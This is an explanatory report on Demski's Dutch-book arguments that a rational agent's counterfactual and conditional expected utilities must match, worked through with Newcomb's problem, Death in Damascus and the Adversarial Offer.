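# Dutch-book arguments for requiring counterfactual expectations to match conditional expectations

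## Conditional expectations, counterfactual expectations and Dutch books

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. Most versions begin with the advice to pick the act with the highest expected utility. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, and expected utility is the average of those numbers over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. This advice leaves open which probabilities to use. The agent can use the probability of an outcome given that it performs the act, which treats the act as evidence about the world, or the probability that the outcome would occur if it performed the act, which treats the act as a change to the world. The two probabilities are the same in most everyday choices, but since the late 1960s philosophers have disagreed about which one a rational agent should act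 on when they differ.

Abram Demski, who writes about decision theory on the discussion forum LessWrong, argued in 2019 that an agent's counterfactual and conditional expectations should match for any act the agent thinks it might perform. He gave a tighter version of the argument in 2020. Both versions use a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together lose it money however things turn out. Demski argued that if the expectations differ, a bookie can profit by selling the agent a bet and buying it back for less. The argument rests on older work about supposition and betting.

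### Two ways to suppose an act

In *Suppositions, Revisions and Decisions*, Elstein and Williams (2014) show that the same proposition can lead to opposite conclusions, depending on how a person supposes it. If Richard Nixon had pressed the nuclear button one night in the 1970s, a war would probably have followed. But if he did press it, some failsafe must have stopped the missiles, since no nuclear war took place. Elstein and Williams trace the difference to what the person may keep as a premise. Someone who learns that Oswald did not shoot Kennedy still has all the evidence that Kennedy was shot, and concludes that somebody else did it. Someone who asks what would have happened without Oswald has to set that evidence aside and find out whether another gunman was waiting.

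Each way of supposing gives an expected utility. Let a be an act, let s range over states of the world that together with the act settle everything the agent cares about, and let u(a, s) be the utility of performing a in state s. The conditional expectation of a is

edt(a) = E(U | a) = Σ P(s | a) · u(a, s), where P(s | a) = P(s and a) / P(a).

The counterfactual expectation of a is

cdt(a) = E(U | do(a)) = Σ P(s | do(a)) · u(a, s).

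The formulas differ only in the weights. P(s | a) is the agent's probability for s after adding "I perform a" to its evidence. P(s | do(a)) is its probability that s would hold if it performed a, according to whatever theory of counterfactuals it uses. The first definition divides by P(a), so edt(a) is defined only when P(a) is above zero.

An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act with the highest edt(a), while one following causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act with the highest cdt(a). The gap for an act is cdt(a) − edt(a), and Demski targets any agent with a nonzero gap.

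### Newcomb's problem

The standard example of a gap between conditional and counterfactual expectations is Newcomb's problem, which William Newcomb invented and Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000 ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice and put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it forecast one-boxing, and nothing otherwise. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever choice the agent makes. Suppose also that the agent cares only about money, values every dollar equally, and before deciding gives itself a 10% chance of one-boxing.

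The opaque box is then full in two kinds of case: the agent one-boxes and the predictor got it right, or the agent two-boxes and the predictor got it wrong. The probability of a full box is

0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.108.

The agent calculates its conditional expectations by treating its act as evidence about the prediction. The box is full with probability 0.99 given one-boxing and 0.01 given two-boxing. The agent calculates its counterfactual expectations in the usual causal way, reasoning that the money is already either in the box or not, so neither act would change the 0.108 probability that the box is full.

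| Act | P(full given the act) | edt | P(full if it did the act) | cdt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One box | 0.99 | $990,000 | 0.108 | $108,000 | −$882,000 |
| Two boxes | 0.01 | $11,000 | 0.108 | $109,000 | +$98,000 |

An EDT agent takes one box, because $990,000 beats $11,000, while a CDT agent takes both, because $109,000 beats $108,000. CDT's $1,000 margin does not depend on the 10% chance of one-boxing, since for any probability p that the box is full, one-boxing comes to $1,000,000p and two-boxing to $1,000 more. That chance does affect the gaps between the conditional and counterfactual expectations. If one-boxing and two-boxing were equally likely, p would be 0.5 and cdt for one-boxing would be $500,000.

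One-boxers and two-boxers can accept every figure in the table, but they disagree about which column should guide the choice. The case for one-boxing, as Elstein and Williams put it, is that one-boxers get rich and two-boxers almost never do. Two-boxers grant this but reply that the predictor has chosen to reward irrational people, and that leaving the transparent box behind costs $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains. Elstein and Williams took the causal side to be the majority view among philosophers. The two methods differ only in the expectations they assign to the separate acts. The gaps cancel when each is weighted by the probability of its act (0.1 × −$882,000 + 0.9 × $98,000 = 0), so before choosing the agent expects $108,900 by either method.

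### What "if I did" may mean

The cdt column assumes that the prediction would have been the same whatever the agent did. That is a natural reading of "would", but not the only one. Gallow argues in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* that the founders of CDT all accepted a counterfactual formulation of the theory but read the counterfactuals differently. Robert Stalnaker, and Allan Gibbard with William Harper, used plain conditionals of the form "if I were to do this, that would result", and weighted the value of each result by the agent's probability for the conditional. Stalnaker and David Lewis developed the best-known account of such conditionals, on which a conditional is true if the result comes about in the possible worlds most similar to ours where the agent performs the act. Brian Skyrms distrusted everyday conditionals because they are ambiguous, and preferred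 to hold fixed the factors that causally affect the outcome but are outside the agent's influence at the time of decision.

Other writers use causal models, which are diagrams of variables with arrows for the influences between them. The notation do(a) comes from this tradition. To evaluate an act, the modeller intervenes by setting the act variable, deleting the arrows into it, and leaving unchanged every variable that the choice does not affect. In Newcomb's problem, this removes the arrow from the agent's character to its act and leaves the prediction unchanged, and the answer is again 0.108.

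Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019) uses "CDT" more broadly than any of these, to cover "any approach at all to counterfactual reasoning", including approaches on which an act can make a difference by logic alone. Suppose that the predictor runs the same calculation that the agent runs when it decides, so the two results must match. An agent that counts this as dependence will hold that if it took one box, the predictor would have predicted one-boxing. Its P(full | do(one box)) may then be 0.99, its cdt for one-boxing $990,000, and its gap zero. An agent can therefore follow CDT in this broad sense and still take one box. This report uses CDT in that sense when discussing Demski's argument.

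Nobody has a settled theory of how to suppose that a calculation had a different result. An earlier post, Demski's *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018), proposes that under any such theory, supposing something true should yield what is true. Supposing that 2 + 2 = 3 may lead to strange arithmetic, but supposing that 2 + 2 = 4 should lead to ordinary arithmetic. Similarly, when an agent supposes that it takes the act it really takes, it should arrive at that act's real consequences.

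The same post describes a small game in which this goes wrong. An agent playing matching pennies picks heads or tails and wins 1 if its opponent fails to counter the pick. The opponent sees the pick first, so the agent always gets 0. But by the agent's counterfactuals, it would have won 1 by picking the other side. It ends up picking whichever side it least expects itself to pick, and its counterfactual expectation for each side settles at 1/2. Its conditional expectation for each side is 0, since it knows how the game goes. If the agent can also sit out for a sure 1/4, a CDT agent keeps playing because it expects 1/2, and keeps getting 0, while an EDT agent takes the 1/4. This is a reason to worry about gaps between the two expectations even without a bookie, though it applies only to an agent that keeps repeating the act and could learn from what happens.

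### Fair prices and sure losses

Turning the worry into a Dutch book requires treating probabilities as prices. *Subjective Probability* (Jeffrey 2004) does this with a ticket worth $10 if there was once life on Mars and nothing if there was not. Someone who thinks $1 is exactly the right price for that ticket has a probability of 1/10 that there was life on Mars. In general, an agent whose probability for X is p expects a ticket that pays $1 if X is true, and nothing otherwise, to pay p × $1 + (1 − p) × $0 = $p on average. So $p is the agent's fair price, at which it is equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. Like the Newcomb figures, this calculation uses money as a measure of utility.

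Some sets of betting prices expose the bettor to a loss whatever the facts are. In *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency*, Mahtani describes Alan, who has a degree of belief of 0.6 that all whales are mammals and 0.5 that not all of them are. He will pay 60p for a ticket that returns £1 if the first claim is true and 50p for one that returns £1 if the second is. A bookie sells him both for £1.10. Exactly one ticket wins, so Alan gets £1 back and loses 10p whether or not all whales are mammals. If his two degrees of belief had added up to 0.9, the bookie would have bought both tickets from him for 90p and collected the £1.

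The rule that Alan breaks, that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1, follows from the axioms of probability. The axioms forbid negative probabilities, assign probability 1 to whatever is certain, and make the probability of "X or Y" the sum of the separate probabilities when X and Y cannot both be true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* shows how to construct a Dutch book against violations of each axiom. In 1955, R. Sherman Lehman and John Kemeny independently proved a converse, that no finite set of ordinary bets guarantees a loss if the prices obey the axioms. This matters because a sure loss would be no objection to Alan's prices if every alternative set of prices also guaranteed one.

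It is unclear what the sure loss proves, because Alan can avoid it by refusing to bet. He may also never meet a bookie, or he may meet one who takes the other side of every bet, which guarantees Alan a gain. The philosopher Alan Hájek calls this a "Czech book". If the problem with Alan's beliefs were the risk of losing money, it would be minor and avoidable.

Most defenders of Dutch-book arguments say the fault is inconsistency, not the loss of money, an idea they trace to Frank Ramsey's "Truth and Probability" (1926). Jeffrey's example is an election with three sages among the candidates. A ticket that pays $1 if a sage wins is worth exactly as much, whatever the result, as three $1 tickets, one on each sage. A person who prices the single ticket differently from the three together has valued the same goods differently because they were described differently. For Jeffrey, the talk of being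 fleeced only dramatizes that inconsistency. Armendt (1993), in *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory*, calls the fault "divided-mind inconsistency", which means giving the same thing, at the same time, two different valuations that guide choice. The bookie merely sells at the higher valuation and buys at the lower. Armendt writes that the objection that there are no cunning bookies around applies to the drama and not to the situation it illustrates.

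This reading assumes that the price of a bundle equals the sum of the prices of its parts, which is often false for real people. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a man with $4 who needs $2 for the bus might happily take either of two $2 gambles but refuse to take both. Stating payoffs in utility avoids some of this problem, provided that the utilities themselves add up. A person can also violate the axioms without valuing the same thing in two different ways. For example, someone who hasn't heard that Fermat's Last Theorem has been proved, and so gives it less than full confidence, need not be pricing anything twice. The case for the axioms as consistency conditions is therefore respectable, but it depends on assumptions about how beliefs guide choices.

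The bookie's knowledge also matters. Mahtani's Betty pays 50p for a ticket that returns £1 if a fair coin has landed heads. The coin has landed tails, so a bookie who had seen the coin could be sure of winning Betty's money, but that would not show anything wrong with Betty. On the usual understanding, a book counts against an agent only if a bookie could plan it from the agent's own probabilities. Alan's bets also all take place at one moment. In a diachronic Dutch book, the bets take place at different times, which raises the further question of whether a change of price is a fault at all.

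### Called-off bets

Demski's argument also uses called-off bets, whose price is a conditional probability. A called-off bet on X given Y works like an ordinary bet on X, except that the bookie cancels it and refunds the price if Y is false.

Suppose rain may prevent a cricket match. The agent gives probability 0.5 to the match going ahead, and probability 0.3 to the match going ahead and the home side winning. It prices a bet that pays $1 if the home side wins, with the price refunded if there is no match, at $0.70. The bookie sells it that bet, then buys two ordinary tickets from it at its own prices. One pays her $1 if the match goes ahead and the home side wins, and costs her $0.30. The other pays her $0.70 if there is no match, and costs her 0.5 × $0.70 = $0.35. The agent has spent $0.70 and taken in $0.65.

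| What happens | The called-off bet pays the agent | The agent pays the bookie on the tickets | Agent's net result, prices included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match, home side wins | $1.00 | $1.00 | −$0.05 |
| Match, home side does not win | $0 | $0 | −$0.05 |
| No match | $0.70 (refund) | $0.70 | −$0.05 |

The two ordinary tickets together reproduce the called-off bet in every case, so only one price for it is safe. Let q be the agent's price for the called-off bet. The tickets that copy it cost P(X and Y) + q × (1 − P(Y)). Set this equal to q and the result is

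q = P(X and Y) / P(Y).

This is the ratio rule, and its right-hand side is the usual definition of P(X | Y). For the cricket match it gives 0.3 / 0.5, or 60 cents. If the price is higher, the bookie proceeds as above, and if it is lower, she reverses every transaction. Her sure profit per dollar staked is P(Y) times the distance between q and the correct ratio, here 0.5 × $0.10. This profit shrinks as Y becomes less probable and is zero when P(Y) is zero, in which case the ratio is undefined.

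In Newcomb's problem, let X be "the opaque box is full" and Y be "the agent takes one box". The agent's probability for Y is 0.1, and its probability for X and Y together is 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099. Since 0.099 / 0.1 = 0.99, it must pay 99 cents for a $1 bet on a full box that is called off unless it one-boxes. The rule extends from yes-or-no questions to sums of money. Consider a contract that pays the agent U dollars, the amount its choice earns, and is called off unless it performs act a. This contract is equivalent to a set of called-off bets, one on each possible amount. The bet that pays x dollars if U = x has a fair price of x × P(U = x | a). These prices add up to E(U | a), so the fair price of the whole contract is edt(a), which for one-boxing is $990,000.

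None of this constrains counterfactual expectations yet. If the agent takes both boxes, the bet conditional on one-boxing is called off and the bookie returns the 99 cents, so nobody has to establish what the opaque box would have held if the agent had taken only that box. An agent can therefore pay 99 cents for the bet, hold that the box would be full with probability 0.108 if it one-boxed, and still obey every rule that a Dutch book has supported so far. Its ordinary probabilities and the probabilities it reaches by supposing do(one box) each satisfy the axioms, but no axiom relates the two sets. A causal decision theorist will add that the two sets measure different things and ought to differ.

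To build a Dutch book from the difference between edt(a) and cdt(a), a bookie has to find a single bet that the agent prices by edt(a) at one time and by cdt(a) at another. Before choosing, the agent uses edt(a) to price a bet that is called off unless it takes action a. Demski looked for the cdt(a) price at the moment of choice, when an agent that follows CDT evaluates everything on offer, including side bets, by what would happen if it acted.

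## The two-stage book, step by step

In Demski's solution, posted in June 2020, the bookie sells the agent a bet just before the agent decides, then offers to buy it back while the agent is deciding. In his 2019 version, *Dutch-Booking CDT*, the agent made a bet as part of its decision and reversed it immediately afterwards. That short note didn't specify exactly which decisions the argument covered, and in *When is CDT Dutch bookable* Demski asked other forum members for a general formulation. The 2020 version applies whenever the agent has a nonzero gap for some act and gives that act a positive probability.

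### The bet before the decision

Let a be an act with a nonzero gap, and let U be the utility that the agent gets from the original decision, leaving out its dealings with the bookie. Just before the decision, the bookie offers the agent a bet B for a price of 2d, where d is a small positive amount. If the agent performs a, B pays it

s · (cdt(a) − U),

and if the agent does anything else, B pays nothing. The factor s is the sign of the gap: +1 if cdt(a) is greater than edt(a), and −1 if it is smaller. A negative payment means that the agent pays the bookie. She writes cdt(a) into the contract as a fixed number when she sells the bet, so both parties can work out the payment from the utility that the agent actually gets.

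B looks like a bargain to the agent. A contract that pays U, and is called off unless the agent performs a, has a fair price of edt(a). When s is −1, B amounts to buying that contract for cdt(a), which is less than the agent thinks it is worth. When s is +1, B amounts to selling it for cdt(a), which is more than the agent thinks it is worth. The 2d is a fee for access to the bargain. The price of a called-off bet is refunded, but the bookie keeps this fee even if the agent does not perform a.

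The expected payment from B, before the decision, is

E(B) = P(a) · E[s · (cdt(a) − U) | a] + (1 − P(a)) · 0

= P(a) · s · (cdt(a) − edt(a))

= P(a) · |cdt(a) − edt(a)|.

The second line follows because cdt(a) is a fixed number and the expected value of U given a is edt(a). The third follows because multiplying the gap by its own sign gives its absolute value. The result is positive whenever P(a) is positive and the gap is not zero, so the bookie can find a price 2d below it.

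The buyer does not have to follow EDT, even though edt(a) appears in the formula. At this stage the agent is choosing whether to buy a bet, not whether to perform a. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the usual rule that the most you should pay for a bet is its expected payoff. That expectation includes edt(a) only because B pays out exactly when the agent performs a. A causal decision theorist gets the same answer by considering what would happen if it bought B. Buying the bet has no influence on the later act or on the state of the world, so the agent weights each combination of act and state by its ordinary probability.

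### The offer during the decision

While the agent is making its decision, the bookie offers to buy B back for d, so the agent's answer becomes part of that decision. If the original acts were a and b, the agent can now perform either one and either keep the bet or sell it, which makes four acts. Any decision rule has to rank all four, and a CDT agent ranks them by what it expects would happen if it performed each one.

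Suppose the agent is considering a. The value it gives B is then

E(B | do(a)) = s · (cdt(a) − E(U | do(a))) = s · (cdt(a) − cdt(a)) = 0.

The bookie set the contract's fixed number to cdt(a) to get this result. By the agent's counterfactual expectations, the expected gain from B would be zero if the agent performed a, so the agent would rather have d.

If the agent is considering b, or any other act besides a, B would be void, so the agent would again prefer d.

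Selling therefore adds exactly d to the counterfactual expectation of every original act. The best original act stays the same, and the agent will always prefer to perform it and sell the bet. The agent has then paid 2d, received d and returned B to the bookie, so it is worse off by d than if it had performed the same act without meeting her.

The bookie can carry out this plan without predicting the agent's choice. She needs to know cdt(a) and edt(a) to write the contract, and P(a) to set the price. The agent knows all of these figures too, so the bookie has no unfair advantage, unlike a bookie who had seen the coin in Mahtani's example of Betty.

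### Newcomb's problem at a thousandth of the stakes

In Newcomb's problem, the agent gives itself a 10% chance of one-boxing, and its two expectations for that act are cdt = $108,000 and edt = $990,000. The gap is negative, so s is −1. At a thousandth of full stakes, the bet on one-boxing pays

(U − 108,000) / 1,000

if the agent takes one box, and nothing if it takes two. If the agent one-boxes and finds the million, it receives $892. If it one-boxes and finds nothing, it owes $108.

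| What happens | Probability before the decision | Payment from the bet |
|---|---|---|
| One box, and it is full | 0.099 | $892 |
| One box, and it is empty | 0.001 | −$108 |
| Two boxes, opaque box full | 0.009 | $0 |
| Two boxes, opaque box empty | 0.891 | $0 |

The expected payment is 0.099 × $892 − 0.001 × $108 = $88.20, which matches the formula's value of 0.1 × $882,000 / 1,000. The bookie asks for $50, and the agent gladly pays.

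She then offers $25 to buy the bet back during the decision. The agent, reasoning causally, believes the opaque box would be full with probability 0.108 if it took only that box. The bet would therefore be worth 0.108 × $892 − 0.892 × $108 = $0. The table below compares the agent's four options after subtracting the $50 it has already paid.

| Option | Counterfactual expectation | Conditional expectation |
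|---|---|---|
| One box, keep the bet | $107,950 | $990,832 |
| One box, sell the bet | $107,975 | $989,975 |
| Two boxes, keep the bet | $108,950 | $10,950 |
| Two boxes, sell the bet | $108,975 | $10,975 |

An agent that follows the middle column takes two boxes and sells the bet. It leaves with $975 if the opaque box is empty and $1,000,975 if it is full. In both cases it has $25 less than it would have without the bookie. The loss is certain only in this sense, since the agent still gains money overall.

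The agent in this example two-boxes, so the bet would have been void even if the agent had kept it. But the book also works when the agent chooses the act it bet on. Suppose the transparent box contains a bill for $1,000, which the agent must pay if it takes both boxes, and everything else stays the same. CDT now recommends one-boxing, by $108,000 to $107,000, and so does EDT, by $990,000 to $9,000. The gap for one-boxing is still −$882,000, so the agent buys the same bet for $50. It then takes one box and sells the bet for $25, although before deciding it had valued the bet at $882 on the condition that it one-boxed. Demski's argument therefore applies to any difference between the two expectations, even one that does not affect which act the agent chooses.

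The small stakes keep the bet from interfering with the decision. At full stakes, the bet would pay U − 108,000. If the agent's probability for a full box rose from 0.108 to 0.110 during deliberation, the bet's value given one-boxing would rise by $2,000. That exceeds the $1,000 margin in favor of two boxes under CDT, so the bet could change the agent's choice. At a thousandth of full stakes, the same revision adds only $2. Even if the agent became certain that the box was full, the bet would be worth $892, still less than the margin.

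### Why an evidential agent keeps the bet

Suppose an agent buys the same bet for $50 but chooses by the right-hand column of the table. Its best option is to take one box and keep the bet. One-boxing is good evidence that the box is full, so an agent that one-boxes expects the bet to pay 0.99 × $892 − 0.01 × $108 = $882 and has no reason to part with the bet for $25. After subtracting the $50 price, the agent will gain $842 if the box is full and lose $158 if it is empty.

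If this agent took two boxes for some reason, it would sell the void bet and lose $25. But this is not a sure loss, because the agent gains if it takes one box and finds it full. For an agent that gives itself a 10% chance of one-boxing, buying the bet with this plan has an expected gain of 0.1 × $832 − 0.9 × $25 = $60.70.

The same thing happens in every decision where the book can start. If an agent values acts by conditional expectation, the bet B is worth |cdt(a) − edt(a)| to it when it performs a. It paid 2d, which was less than P(a) times that amount, so it turns down an offer of d. The bet's value to the agent does change between the two offers, because B is worth more if the agent performs a than it was when a was only a possibility. But the earlier value was the average of the later ones, weighted by the probabilities of the acts. The causal agent's values are not related in this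 way, since it pays $50 for the bet and then values it at zero whatever it does.

In *Dutch-Booking CDT*, Demski had already claimed that only CDT is open to this kind of book, while granting that both rules can be inconsistent over time. An agent that follows CDT in his broad sense can still avoid the book if its counterfactuals let the prediction depend on its decision. Its counterfactual and conditional expectations for one-boxing then match, so B is worth nothing to it from the start, and the bookie can't sell it the bet at any positive price.

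### How large the sure loss can be

Demski's prices of 2d and d are convenient, but the bookie can do better. Let p be the price at which she sells B and r the price at which she buys it back. The agent will buy if p is below P(a) · |cdt(a) − edt(a)|, and it will sell if r is above zero. Its sure loss is p − r, so

sure loss < P(a) · |cdt(a) − edt(a)|.

The bookie can get as close to this limit as she likes by charging almost the full value of the bet and buying it back for almost nothing. In the Newcomb example, she could sell the bet for $88.19 and buy it back for one cent, making $88.18. With Demski's prices, her profit is always less than half the limit, here $44.10. The limit is proportional to the bet's stakes.

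The limit falls as the act becomes less probable. In Newcomb's problem, the probability of one-boxing also affects the gap, because the agent's probability that the box is full depends on it. If the agent one-boxes with probability x, its probability for a full box is 0.99x + 0.01(1 − x), and the gap for one-boxing is −$980,000 × (1 − x). The limit at full stakes is therefore $980,000 × x(1 − x).

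| Probability of one-boxing | Size of the gap for one-boxing | Limit on the sure loss, at a thousandth of full stakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $490,000 | $245.00 |
| 0.1 | $882,000 | $88.20 |
| 0.01 | $970,200 | $9.70 |
| 0.001 | $979,020 | $0.98 |

As the agent becomes more confident that it will two-box, its counterfactual and conditional expectations for one-boxing move further apart, but the bookie can make less money from the difference.

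The bookie could bet on two-boxing instead. The gap for that act is +$98,000, so the bet would pay the agent (109,000 − U) / 1,000 if it took both boxes. That is $108 if the opaque box is empty and −$892 if it is full. The bet is worth 0.9 × $98 = $88.20 beforehand, the same as the bet on one-boxing. The two values must match whenever there are only two acts and the gaps sum to zero when weighted by the probabilities of the acts. A bookie who sold both bets and bought both back could make almost $176.40, because one bet is void and the other has a counterfactual expectation of zero whichever act the agent considers.

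How much the size of the loss matters depends on what a Dutch book is supposed to prove. If it is supposed to expose an inconsistency, a sure loss of one cent does so as well as a sure loss of $88. Demski also considers a more lenient standard from logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing time should assign probabilities to claims it has not yet proved or refuted. Such a reasoner cannot avoid every Dutch book, so the theory requires only that a bookie with limited computing power cannot win unlimited money from it. Demski suggests that a similar standard might allow an agent to have larger gaps for improbable acts and to keep them for longer.

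### The premises and the conclusion

The argument needs four premises.

1. The agent gives act a a positive probability just before it decides. If P(a) were zero, edt(a) would be undefined. Filling in a value for edt(a) by some other method would not rescue the book, since the agent would still be certain that B was void and would not pay anything for it.

2. The bets leave the decision undisturbed. Buying B must not change how likely the agent is to perform a, or what it expects to follow from a, and the agent must not believe that buying B would bring about some unrelated harm. The offer to buy B back splits a into two acts, one with the sale and one without it, and their probabilities must add up to the old P(a). One of them may be zero. Demski points out that ordinary Dutch-book arguments make a similar assumption, because nobody asks whether accepting a bet against X would make X more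 likely.

3. The agent prices B by conditional expectation before the decision and by counterfactual expectation during it. The first part also requires the agent to value B as something it will hold until it pays out. An agent that foresaw both the $25 offer and its own acceptance would value the bet at $25, and would refuse to pay $50 for it.

4. A sure loss from bets made at different times is a mark of irrationality. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, also constructed a diachronic Dutch book against CDT. The premise is controversial because diachronic books can be made against people who seem perfectly reasonable. Mahtani notes that, on the usual understanding of Dutch books, there is one in support of the Reflection Principle, which requires a person's present beliefs to agree with the beliefs they expect to have later. She calls this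 an unwelcome result.

Given these premises, an agent with a nonzero gap for a is irrational. The conclusion is that, for every act a with P(a) > 0, a rational agent has

E(U | do(a)) = E(U | a).

If the agent is certain that it will perform a, the right-hand side is E(U). The equation then requires that supposing a should not change what the agent already expects. This is close to the condition Demski proposed in 2018, that supposing something true should yield what is true. The conclusion does not apply when P(a) is zero.

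The equation also does not determine which of the two expectations should change when they differ. An agent facing Newcomb's problem could satisfy it by adopting counterfactuals on which the prediction depends on its decision, which would raise its cdt for one-boxing to $990,000. The agent could instead decide that its act is no evidence about the prediction, because the predictor knows nothing relevant that the agent doesn't. Its edt for one-boxing would then fall to match its cdt, and both rules would recommend taking two boxes. Demski presented the 2020 argument as a constraint on theories of counterfactuals and said he did not take it to favour EDT over CDT.

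## Books built on Death in Damascus and on the Adversarial Offer

In Demski's 2019 Dutch book, the agent buys a bet at its counterfactual price and then gives it up at its conditional price, which reverses the order used in the 2020 version. His example is Death in Damascus, a story that Gibbard and Harper brought into decision theory.

### Death in Damascus

Solomon (2025) retells the Death in Damascus story in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*. Death keeps an appointment book that gives the place and time of each person's death. He fills it in weeks ahead, and it is never wrong. A man meets Death in the market at Damascus and learns that they have an appointment the next day. He can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and he will live only if he is in the city the book does not name.

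Let survival be worth 1 and death 0. The man's conditional expectation is 0 for both acts, because wherever he goes, the book will have named that city. His counterfactual expectations depend on what he thinks is already in the book:

cdt(stay) = P(the book names Aleppo)

cdt(flee) = P(the book names Damascus).

These add up to 1, so at least one of them is 1/2 or more.

The man cannot easily settle on either act. Death seemed surprised to see him, so he may begin by thinking that the book names Aleppo, which makes staying look better. But as he leans towards staying, he gains evidence that the book names Damascus, and fleeing starts to look better. Solomon favors an account on which a rational person works out which act has the higher counterfactual expectation, raises their probability of doing it, revises their probabilities for the book, and repeats until nothing changes. Here the process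 stops when the man gives each act and each city a probability of 1/2. A commenter on *Dutch-Booking CDT* suggested that a CDT agent in this position might instead never stop reconsidering.

At the stopping point, both acts have a counterfactual expectation (cdt) of 0.5 and a conditional expectation (edt) of 0, so both gaps are +0.5. The man is certain that he will die, yet he thinks each act would have an even chance of saving him. The gaps do not cancel when weighted by the probabilities of the acts, because the value of an act in Damascus depends entirely on whether it matches the forecast. They canceled in Newcomb's problem because the second box adds $1,000 whatever the predictor forecast.

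### A bet made together with the act

Demski adds a side bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if the agent survives. The agent can stay or flee, with or without the bet, which makes four acts. Since it chooses the bet as part of the act, it values the bet at 0.5 × 3 − 1 = +0.5 and accepts. Immediately after the act, before the agent has learned anything else, the bookie offers it 0.5 for its promise to pay 3 if it survives. The agent now knows which city it chose and is certain that Death will be there, so it takes the 0.5.

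| What happens | Side bet | Later deal | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent survives | +2 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| The agent dies | −1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

The Dutch book works even if Death is fallible. The agent accepts the side bet if its counterfactual probability of survival is above 1/3. It accepts the later deal if its conditional probability of survival is below 1/6, so Death's appointment book only has to be right more than five times in six.

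The agent wants the side bet even if it foresees the whole scheme. The bookie offers the later deal whether or not the agent made the side bet, and the agent knows that it will accept. By its counterfactual figures, it expects to lose 3 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 1 on that deal. Adding the side bet reduces the expected loss to 0.5. Refusing the later deal would be better still, but Demski assumes that the agent cannot stop itself from accepting.

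The timing of the offers determines the order of the prices. The side bet is part of the decision, so the agent prices it counterfactually. After the act, the agent has nothing left to choose between and its ordinary probabilities already take the act into account, so the later price is conditional. In the two-stage book, the first offer comes before the decision, so the conditional price comes first.

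A bookie can extract the same amount in Damascus with either version. With a payout of 3, the 2019 bookie can charge almost 1.5 for the side bet and cancel it for almost nothing. At the same scale, a bookie using the 2020 scheme could sell two bets, one on staying and one on fleeing, for almost 0.75 each.

Demski replaced the 2019 version because a bet bundled with an act can change which act the agent chooses. This does no harm in Death in Damascus, where the bet is equally attractive in either city. But if the gap between counterfactual and conditional expectations is for an act that the agent considers inferior and hardly ever performs, the bookie has to make the bet generous enough to draw the agent to that act. An agent that performs the act for the sake of the bet may no longer have the conditional expectation that the bookie meant to exploit. A commenter raised this objection with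 a case about cosmic rays, and concluded that Demski had found a book for Death in Damascus but not for gaps in general. Demski replied by moving the first bet to before the decision and the second into the decision itself, the order he used in 2020.

### The Adversarial Offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer begin with a scheme that needs only one choice. A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy. Both believe that her prediction is right with probability 0.75, and the buyer can't randomize in a way she can't foresee. The set-up resembles Death in Damascus, except that the buyer can decline both boxes.

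Let p1 and p2 be the buyer's probabilities that the seller predicted he would buy B1 or B2, and let p0 be his probability that she predicted he would buy nothing. There is money in B1 if she predicted B2 or nothing, and in B2 if she predicted B1 or nothing. So

P(money in B1) + P(money in B2) = (p0 + p2) + (p0 + p1) = 1 + p0 ≥ 1.

Two probabilities that add up to at least 1 cannot both be below 1/2. At least one box therefore has an even chance or better of holding $3, which makes it worth at least $1.50 to a buyer who ignores what his choice would reveal. He expects to gain at least 50 cents by buying it, so under CDT he should buy a box, whatever his probabilities are.

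If he buys a box, it contains money only if the seller was wrong, so the expected result is 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. The table shows the figures for a buyer who is sure that the seller predicted a purchase and thinks she was equally likely to have predicted either box.

| Act | edt | cdt | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$0.25 | +$0.50 | +$0.75 |
| Buy B2 | −$0.25 | +$0.50 | +$0.75 |
| Buy nothing | $0 | $0 | $0 |

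Unlike an EDT agent, who buys nothing, a CDT agent buys a box, and as soon as he has paid, he and the seller both believe it is probably empty.

Two-boxers already had an answer to the complaint that they end up poorer in Newcomb's problem. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, adds that for almost any two decision theories, there is a case where one does better on average than the other, and he describes one with several choices where EDT predictably does worse than CDT. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept a version of this point, since a problem could simply reward people for using a particular theory. They think the Adversarial Offer is different because the buyer chooses to lose money he could have kept, and because other people can profit from setting it up, whereas nobody profits from giving one-boxers a million dollars.

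A causal decision theorist could object that the 25-cent loss is a conditional expectation, and so assumes the disputed way of valuing acts. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the two sides disagree about what "expectation" means. But the seller's profit does not depend on how anyone values an act. If she sells 100 boxes and is right about 75 of the buyers, she takes in $100 and pays out $75.

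### Paying to avoid Tuesday's choice

The seller might turn the expected loss into a sure one by letting the buyer return the box for a small fee, since the buyer regrets the purchase as soon as he has made it. But a buyer who foresees that he will return the box may not buy it. Demski's 2019 bookie avoids this problem by offering her second deal to everyone, and Oesterheld and Conitzer avoid it by putting the extra choice first.

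The seller makes her prediction on Sunday, and the buyer will face the Adversarial Offer on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel it if he pays her 20 cents. A CDT buyer knows that if he does not pay, he will buy a box on Tuesday, even if he does not know which one. On Monday he treats that purchase like any other future event and expects to lose 25 cents on it. He therefore pays the 20 cents, although he could have refused both offers and lost nothing.

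The seller does not need to predict what the buyer will do on Monday. She also does not need to know more than he does, because a third party could make the prediction and fill the boxes, and she could offer them without looking inside. The loss does not depend on the buyer using CDT on Monday either, since a buyer who used EDT that day but knew he would use CDT on Tuesday would also pay.

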